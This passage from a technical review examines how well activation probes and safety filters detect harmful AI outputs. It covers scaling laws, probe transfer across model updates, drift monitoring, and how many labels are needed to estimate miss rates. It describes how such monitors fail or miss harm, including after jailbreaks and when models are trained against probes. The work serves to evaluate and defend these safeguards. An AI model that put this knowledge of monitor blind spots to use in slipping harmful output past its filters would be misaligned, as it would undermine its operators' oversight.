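A is the fitted error at one billion parameters, and each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−α). The table gives the results for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5, with errors calculated from the fitted law.

| Task | Error at 1B | Error at 70B | Effect of doubling the size |
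|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.009 | × 0.75 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.020 | × 0.75 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.059 | × 0.86 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.071 | × 0.87 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.042 | × 0.88 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.065 | × 0.89 |

If scores follow two bell curves of equal spread, a general-harm filter with a 1% false alarm rate would miss 52% of harmful requests at 1B and 16% at 70B. Wu and Wei also fitted the law directly to miss rates at false alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, and it worked about as well as it did for AUROC.

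The jailbreak task uses mostly the same requests as the general-harm task, but disguises them. The probe's error on jailbreaks at 70B is still higher than its error on general harm at 1B, so disguising the requests raises error more than scaling the model from 1B to 70B lowers it.

With fewer labels, the error is higher. For D labels,

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N),

where B is a constant for each task and family. With no labels the error is 0.5, and as labels accumulate it falls towards E(N). It gets halfway there when D = B/√N, so a model four times larger needs half as many labels. On the truth task, B is about 3,400 for Qwen2.5. The 7-billion-parameter model should then have an error of 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.095 with unlimited ones. The error of the last-token probe falls more gradually, and Wu and Wei had to add another constant to fit it.

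Probes on larger models also have more weights, from about 21,500 to 655,000 for the all-layer probe, but this probably isn't why the error falls. Adding a small neural network to the last-token probe made almost no difference, and the larger models needed fewer labels even though their probes had more weights. But the width of the activation vector predicts the error about as well as the parameter count does, so the data don't show which of the two matters.

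### Predicting the next model

To test the law, Wu and Wei fitted it to at least three of a family's smallest models and predicted the error for the next size up. With the most labels, 72% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Across the whole range from 32 to a million labels, only 47% were within 0.02.

Missing by 0.02 is a large error when the value being predicted is often below 0.1, so a stricter test compares the law with the assumption that the next model will be no better than the last. The law's prediction was within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the assumption of no change. Its advantage was greater over larger jumps in model size. From Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, the law predicted the errors at 32 and 72 billion to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the assumption of no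 change.

The error fell with size in every combination of task and family, but sometimes only slightly. For policy violations, doubling the size of a Gemma-4 model lowered the error by only about 3%. On the truth task, the reduction per doubling ranged from 7% for Ministral-3 to 24% for Qwen3.5. Operators therefore have to fit the law to their own model family. Two sizes aren't enough for the fit, because pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models gave values of α from −0.08 to 0.57.

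Two kinds of model don't fit neatly:

- **Post-trained models**, which are the ones that companies deploy. On the truth task, the post-trained Qwen2.5 models had 13% to 40% less error than the base models at 100,000 labels. The law fitted to the base models overestimated their error at every size and number of labels. Two newer post-trained Qwen models were slightly worse than the base-model law predicted.
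- **Mixture-of-experts models**, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their errors matched those of ordinary models with a size somewhere between the active and total parameter counts, closer to the total.

All the models read the same texts, so the law describes how well larger models represent a given text. It doesn't show whether the harmful text they write themselves is harder to recognise.

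### Three kinds of margin inside a model

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) measured margins directly at every layer of nine post-trained models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. Their probes classify prompts rather than outputs, using the activations at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything.

At each layer, let h be the activation vector for a prompt. Sim and Park define three margins, given here with the signs reversed so that positive means unsafe:

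- **Distance to class means:** ‖h − μ_safe‖ − ‖h − μ_unsafe‖, where each μ is the average activation of the training prompts in that class.
- **Nearest neighbours:** the average distance from h to its eight nearest safe training prompts, minus the average distance to its eight nearest unsafe ones. Distance here depends only on the angle between vectors.
- **Linear boundary:** w·z + b, where z is h after standardising each coordinate, and a logistic regression supplies the weights w and the constant b.

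The linear margin is the log-odds of harm, so it equals the output margin at a threshold of 0.5. The distance to class means is in the units of the activations, so raw distances aren't comparable between models.

Geometry-Lite condenses the three margins across all layers into 39 numbers and feeds them to another logistic regression. Nearly all the useful information came from how far the margins were on one side of the boundary, and for how many layers. Their changes from layer to layer added almost nothing. The table gives the AUROC on seven safety benchmarks combined.

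| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B, 8B, 70B) | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.964 |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 8B, 14B) | 0.939 | 0.956 | 0.960 |

Increasing model size reduced the error much less here than in Wu and Wei's experiments. The error fell by 31% from the smallest Llama model to the largest, whereas the general-harm law for Qwen2.5 would predict a fall of about 81% over the same range. The error hardly changed with size among the Gemma models.

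Imperfect labels could explain some of the difference. If 4% of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect classifier would have an AUROC of only 0.96. Wu and Wei suspect that noisy labels also caused the looser fit on policy violations. Two of their sources for that task, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, are among Sim and Park's benchmarks.

Sim and Park chose BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat as a hard subset before comparing methods. AUROC was about 0.07 lower on this subset for every method, and Geometry-Lite scored 0.883. They then trained the probes on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh. The last two columns of the table give the averages when the seventh was one of the hard benchmarks.

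| Margins used | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, new hard benchmark | Caught at 5% false alarms, new hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class means | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The simplest margin, based on class means, separated safe from unsafe prompts least well on the training benchmarks but best on the new, harder ones. In the later layers, the average gap between safe and unsafe prompts fell from 1.05 times their spread on the training benchmarks to 0.96 times on the new ones. With the linear boundary, it fell from 2.8 to 0.85. A logistic regression can exploit any feature that separates its training examples, including quirks of a particular benchmark, so wide margins on the training benchmarks are weak evidence of wide margins on new text.

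### A simulated collapse

Every probe discussed so far was trained on the model it read. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied a probe that stays fixed while the model changes. They trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from a small Qwen model's activations, with each activation vector scaled to length 1. They then altered the vectors to imitate a model update, without retraining the classifier.

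AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance, while average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues report that 72% of the wrong verdicts had more than 80% confidence. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily miss this failure. The researchers conclude that developers must retrain safety classifiers after every model update.

They say that a change of 0.02, or about 1°, is enough to cause the collapse. But for independent noise, one of the three changes they tried, 0.02 is the size of the noise in each of 896 coordinates. The noise vector's length is therefore

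0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60.

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original vector, which has a length of 1, so the tangent of the angle between the old and new vectors is about 0.60 and the angle is about 31°. A typical coordinate of the original vector is 0.033, so the noise is more than half as large as the numbers it alters.

The same setting produces much smaller changes under the other two methods:

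| Simulated change | Angle at 0.02 | Angle at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in every coordinate | 31° | 77° |
| The same small vector added to every text | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Partial rotation of all the vectors | 1.8° | 13.5° |

Sahoo and colleagues report that all three changes reduced AUROC to roughly chance at the highest setting, which is hard to explain. Adding the same vector to every text shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount. This can push many texts across the threshold, but it hardly changes their ranking, so AUROC should barely move. The rotation at 0.15 should also have little effect, because it disturbs each coordinate by about as much as independent noise of 0.008, and the paper reports only small losses for changes below 0.01.

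Even the result for independent noise doesn't fit a linear classifier well. In the model with two bell curves, noise of relative size r reduces the separation d to d/√(1 + r²). If noise of 0.01 lowers AUROC from 0.85 to 0.80, then r is about 0.7. Noise of 0.028 should then make r about 2 and lower AUROC to about 0.68, but Sahoo and colleagues measured 0.4975.

Their own explanation predicts even less damage. They assume a typical score of 1 and, at a setting of 0.02, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6, which would reverse only about 5% of verdicts. The sudden collapse needs another explanation, possibly a mistake in how the code processed the altered vectors.

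The paper also claims that post-training makes a model harder to monitor, because toxic and harmless comments were about 20% less separable in a post-trained model than in a base model. But the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the post-trained one had 4 billion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. Wu and Wei compared base and post-trained Qwen2.5 models of the same size and found that probes worked better after post-training, although they tested this only on the truth task.

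### Old probes on real successors

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated changes may not resemble real updates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested real updates. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on text from its stronger R1 model. Each successor had the same architecture as its base model, so the probe could take the new activations as input without any conversion.

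In a preliminary run, distillation rotated the activations by roughly 16° to 38° on average, comparable to the 31° in the simulation. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 across the eight successors.

Geometry explains much of this. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's direction. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds, and the line between their centres turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. A 30° turn leaves 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. Tsatsos measured turns of 17° to 35°, and on the distilled models the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that new probes achieved. Real updates move similar texts in similar ways, unlike independent noise, which moves every text in a different direction.

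The margins were less stable than the ranking. Tsatsos also tested the probes on requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, using the default threshold of 0.5. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of these requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. They still separated these requests from toxic ones about as well as before (AUROC changed by no more than about 0.04), so the scores of the toxic requests probably rose too.

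*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found the same weakness in more tests. Its thresholds were meant to give a 1% false alarm rate. The old threshold blocked too much in eight of nine cases after one group of updates, and too much or too little in three of nine after another. Changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the change in the false alarm rate. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with 1% above the threshold, raising the mean by half a standard deviation increases the false alarm rate to 3.4%. Increasing the standard deviation by half instead raises it to 6.0%.

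### Moving a probe to a different kind of model

A probe trained on one model must be converted before it can read the activations of a model with a different architecture. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and calculated the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. Applying the same rotation to the probe's weights gives a probe for the second model without new labels.

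Probes trained on one model were transferred to another, using six models from four families, all with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Probes based on the difference between class means transferred best, which agrees with Sim and Park's results for new benchmarks. On XSTest, their AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.98 for probes of the same kind trained on the new model. With the threshold set on similar harmless prompts to give 5% false alarms, the transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts and the newly trained ones caught 86%. Transferred logistic regressions caught only 51%.

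When Alpman and Altun instead set the threshold on harmless prompts from a different dataset, the false alarm rate rose to 31%. But the rate was 27% even for probes trained on the new model, so the change of prompts caused most of the increase.

An old probe is less reliable in some other situations:

- **The label depends on the model's behaviour.** A probe for whether a model is about to change its answer to please the user transferred poorly, partly because different models give in on different questions. For logistic regressions, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62.
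- **The probe reads the point where the answer forms.** *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes between base and post-trained versions of the same models. They worked almost as well as before on the tokens of the text itself, but only partly at the position where the model forms its answer.
- **Developers train the model against the probe.** In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the weights of retrained probes turned by up to about 90° during such training, while the old probe stayed where it was. A newly fitted probe could still detect harmful content.

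### What retraining changes

Alpman and Altun point out that retraining a probe is usually better than carrying it over to a new model when developers still have the labelled texts. Retraining only requires running the texts through the new model and fitting a small classifier. Carrying a probe over is mainly useful when the texts are private or deleted.

A retrained probe still needs a new threshold. Its scores come from a new fit to new activations, so a margin of 2 may not mean the same as it did for the old probe. Wu and Wei's law predicts how well the new probe will rank texts, but not what scores it will give them.

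Retraining a probe on labelled texts from older models adapts it only to the new generator's representations. The new generator's outputs may contain kinds of harm that are missing from those texts, so developers need labelled outputs from the new generator to cover them.

None of these studies measured how probes perform on each generator's own harmful outputs as the generator grows. The Grover experiment is a rough guide, because its retrained detectors came from the same models as the generators. Accuracy hardly changed with size when the detector and generator were equally large, so the larger detector's advantage roughly cancelled out the greater difficulty of the larger generator's text. The same could happen with retrained probes, although the Grover detectors identified machine-written text rather than harm.

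## Testing a filter again when the generator is replaced

An operator who replaces the generator knows when the change happened but not how it affected the filter's margins. Comparing scores from before and after the replacement can show that the margins have moved, and it takes little effort because it needs no labels. The operator needs labelled outputs to tell whether the filter now misses more harm.

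### Comparing scores without labels

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures how much two sets of scores differ. It is the largest gap, at any value, between the share of old margins at or below that value and the share of new ones. If 80% of the old margins and 55% of the new ones are at or below −1, the gap there is 0.25, so the statistic is at least 0.25. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for sets whose ranges don't overlap.

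In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) built a monitor based on the KS statistic. The monitor keeps a classifier's first 100 or 200 scores as a reference and compares them with the same number of recent scores. It raises an alarm when the statistic passes a level that streams of ordinary prompts rarely reach. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from another source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks.

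Leong ran 800 such streams, using four classifiers and five kinds of shift. In 694 of them (86.8%), the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift set off no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. In the other 106 streams, the alarm went off too early or also went off on the matching stream, so none of them were missed shifts.

The monitor's false-alarm rate depended on the traffic. Leong tested only one classifier on a mix that included creative writing, code and long conversations, and there the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of harmless streams. Resetting the alarm level using representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

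The delay matters little for a planned upgrade, since the operator can run both generators on the same prompts before launch and compare all the scores at once. Because the prompts are the same, a change in users can't explain any difference in the scores. Leong changed the prompts and had no generator in the test, so the 86.8% may not apply to a model upgrade.

### A change in scores is not a loss of accuracy

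Leong stresses that the benchmark measures how well a monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have scored them higher and set off the alarm. In another test, Leong used 22 attack prompts that had fooled one of the classifiers. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most of them scored like harmless text.

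The problem is worse when harmful outputs are rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful and the scores of the harmless ones stay the same, the KS statistic for the two distributions can't exceed 0.01, even if the filter starts missing every harmful output. The alarm level in one of Leong's experiments was 0.29, so this change would not have triggered it.

If the mean margin of harmful outputs falls from 2 to 1.5 with a spread of 1, the miss rate rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. The KS statistic for this change is about 0.20 for the harmful outputs alone but 0.002 for all outputs. Distinguishing a difference of 0.002 from chance would take roughly a million scores from each generator. *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly warns that particular kinds of abuse can increase while the overall distribution of text changes only modestly.

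An alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong. If the new generator's harmless outputs score further below the threshold than the old generator's did, the KS statistic rises while the filter's errors fall.

### Correcting for a shift without labels

Leong also tried to adapt the classifiers after an alarm, using conformal prediction. This method gives each text a set of possible labels, chosen so that the set contains the true label in a given share of cases, such as 90%. The classifier abstains if the set contains both labels or neither. The 90% guarantee holds only if new texts resemble the labelled ones used for calibration.

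When the new generator's texts differ from the calibration texts, reweighting can give more influence to the calibration texts that most resemble the new ones. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression to tell old texts from new ones by the classifier's activations. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the two groups so completely that almost every calibration text got the minimum weight. Because the weights were nearly all equal, the reweighting had almost no effect, and no error message appeared.

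Compressing the activations to 32 numbers raised the share of Llama Guard 3's sets that contained the true label from 55.5% to 88.5% on public jailbreaks. But all the calibration texts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so this test doesn't show how well the method would handle a change in writing style alone.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) offer a better case for monitoring without fresh labels. They trained probes on a guard's activations to estimate the probability that each verdict was wrong, with one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. They then added harmful and harmless examples from ten harm categories that the probes hadn't seen in training. The monitor detected all ten categories in all 100 runs, typically once the new material made up about 11.5% of traffic.

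The probes learned from labelled examples, so their estimates are reliable only while the probes remain calibrated on current traffic. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that some changes in accuracy can go undetected. In their system, an alarm leads to an audit with new labels. In 79 of the 100 runs, refitting the probes on these labels restored the earlier standard within the labelling budget.

The number of blocked outputs is a poor warning sign because it doesn't include harmful outputs that the filter misses. Average confidence can also mislead, as it did in the simulated failure of old probes that Sahoo and colleagues reported.

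### How many labels a low miss rate takes

Even a perfect test result proves little if the sample is small. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding no misses among n independent harmful outputs is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n.

Doctors use the same rule for complications that haven't yet occurred, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). With no misses among 300 harmful outputs, the miss rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful outputs with no misses, or about 4,700 with one.

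Finding 3,000 harmful outputs takes the most work. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample needs about 300,000 outputs to include that many. OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6, and at that rate the sample would need about 35 million.

Safer generators make it harder to collect unsafe answers for testing a filter. On severe biology prompts, OpenAI reports that the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Collecting 3,000 unsafe answers would take about 53,000 such prompts with Sol and 1.5 million with Astra. Testers can use jailbreaks to get harmful outputs faster, but the measured miss rate then applies to outputs produced by those jailbreaks. Thousands of answers to the same few prompts also provide much less information than the formula assumes, because they aren't independent.

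Language models can label more cheaply than people, but their errors limit how low a miss rate their labels can establish. Sandoval and Topcu's labeller, GPT-5-Nano, agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of items, which is too little agreement to establish a miss rate below 0.1%.

### Which outputs to label

An operator can't label every output, so it has to sample. Stratified sampling divides the outputs into bins by classifier score, labels a random sample from each bin, and weights the results by the bins' sizes. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends it for platforms that have to report how much harmful content their moderation misses. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people decide the labels.

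The earlier filter, with a 7.0% miss rate, recognises most harmful outputs easily but scores 5% of them like harmless text. The table shows a million outputs, 1% of them harmful, and the typical result of labelling 10,000.

| Output margin | Outputs | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful outputs found | Outputs per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 833,000 | 434 | 6,000 | 3 | 139 |
| −1 to 0 | 135,000 | 271 | 3,000 | 6 | 45 |
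| 0 or more (blocked) | 32,000 | 9,295 | 1,000 | 292 | 32 |

The operator multiplies each count by the number of outputs each label represents. This gives an estimated 3 × 139 + 6 × 45 = 687 misses and 292 × 32 = 9,344 harmful outputs caught, for a miss rate of 6.8%. Without these weights, the estimated miss rate would be 9 out of 301, or 3.0%.

Labelling only borderline and blocked outputs would be a serious mistake here, although content platforms already pay special attention to borderline cases. *QUEST* (2021), which describes how one moderation system manages its review queues, calls human review of borderline content a crucial step. With labels from only borderline and blocked outputs, the operator would find none of the 434 misses in the first row and would estimate a miss rate of 2.8%. Even if the operator labelled 6,000 outputs from that row and found nothing harmful, by the rule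 of three the row could still contain about 400 harmful outputs.

*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) studies how to divide a fixed number of labels between bins. The ideal division gives more labels to bins that are large or have mixed contents. In this example, random sampling gives the miss rate a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and even the ideal division would lower it only to 2.4, because most misses are in the largest bin, where finding them takes many labels. If the filter had no such blind spot, the ideal division would lower the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.9.

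A second classifier can help find harmful outputs that the first one misses. Leong compared scores from two classifiers on 49 attack prompts that the first had scored as safe. With Llama Guard 3 as the second classifier, unusually large disagreements between the scores exposed 37 of the 49. An operator could put confidently passed outputs with large disagreements in a separate bin and label more of them. The other confidently passed outputs still need some labels, because both classifiers can miss the same harm.

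### What a new threshold can repair

After measuring the new margins, the operator can set a new threshold to correct for a uniform shift in the scores, but this won't correct for more overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless outputs.

In the table, both bell curves have a spread of 1, and the operator resets the threshold to bring the false alarm rate back to 2.3%.

| Harmful mean, harmless mean | Misses, old threshold | False alarms, old threshold | Misses after reset |
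|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −2 (old generator) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2.5, −1.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 2, −1.5 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1.5, −1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 15.9% |

The harmless scores are the same for all three new generators, so the operator raises the threshold by the same 0.5 each time. This fully corrects the filter in the first case but leaves the miss rate at nearly seven times its old value in the last. Ordinary traffic is almost entirely harmless, so an operator who sets the threshold from it alone can't tell which case applies. In the last two cases, the operator has to accept more errors or improve the filter, for example by retraining it on labelled outputs from the new generator.

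Setting the threshold also takes more data than operators may expect. If an operator picks a threshold that 10 of 1,000 harmless outputs exceed, the actual false alarm rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. The operator should then measure errors on different outputs, because a threshold usually performs better on the data used to choose it.

### What developers say about retesting

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they test their filters when they introduce new models, but published error rates are hard to compare across generators. OpenAI trains and tunes GPT-5.6's activation classifiers separately for each model. Its text classifiers are an updated version of those used for GPT-5.5 and earlier models.

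On difficult examples that experts had checked, the complete GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI gives one set of figures for Sol, Terra and Luna, although Luna doesn't have the activation classifiers, so any difference in miss rates between the three models would not show up. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) says the updated models have the "same set of safeguards", but those safeguards may not have the same error rates on new text.

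Before releasing Astra, OpenAI checked that its safeguards still covered the jailbreaks found in earlier tests, and began a new round of attacks. Replaying old attacks is useful because the new model may answer them differently. Attack tests can reveal weaknesses, but they don't estimate how often the filter misses harm in general. In every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks the institute reported.

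Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a programme that paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. Before Claude Opus 4 launched, they attacked the new classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and less capable model. This first phase couldn't show how the classifiers would score Opus 4's answers. The programme moved to Opus 4 afterwards.

Anthropic had other tests on the newer models. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, US and UK government testers tried several versions of the classifiers on models such as Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. After launch, Anthropic uses slower monitors to estimate how often harmful material gets through and how often the classifiers block harmless material.

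### A test that isolates generator size

Successive commercial models differ in too many ways to show what size does to the margins. Researchers could isolate its effect with a ladder of models that differ only in size:

1. Choose one family with many sizes, such as Qwen2.5, and give every model the same post-training.
2. Give all the models the same harmful and harmless prompts, with the same sampling settings and length limit.
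3. Score every answer with one guard, keeping its weights, instructions and threshold fixed.
4. Have people label each answer as a refusal, another harmless answer or a harmful answer, without seeing the guard's score or which model wrote it.
5. For each size, plot separate histograms of the margins of harmful and harmless answers, and count the refusals apart from both.

Refusals should be counted separately because they can dominate the average margin. OpenAI reports that refusals on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. If refusals had a margin of −6 and all other answers a margin of 1, this increase alone would lower the average margin from −3.1 to −5.4, even though the filter would miss the same share of the remaining harmful answers.

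Refusals can also change which harmful answers are left. A larger model might refuse blatant requests and comply only with subtle ones, which would lower the average margin of its harmful answers even if it wrote just as a smaller model does. Researchers should therefore report the margins of all harmful answers, since these determine the miss rate. They should also compare answers to prompts that every model complied with, which comes closer to isolating how size changes the writing.

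The researchers would need about 680 independent harmful answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15%. For seven model sizes, that is nearly 4,800 answers. Larger models may refuse too often to produce 680 each. A second version of the test could use models fine-tuned in the same way to comply with every request, though the fine-tuning might change the style of their answers.

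Experts should also judge whether harmful instructions would work, since the miss rate doesn't show how dangerous each miss is.
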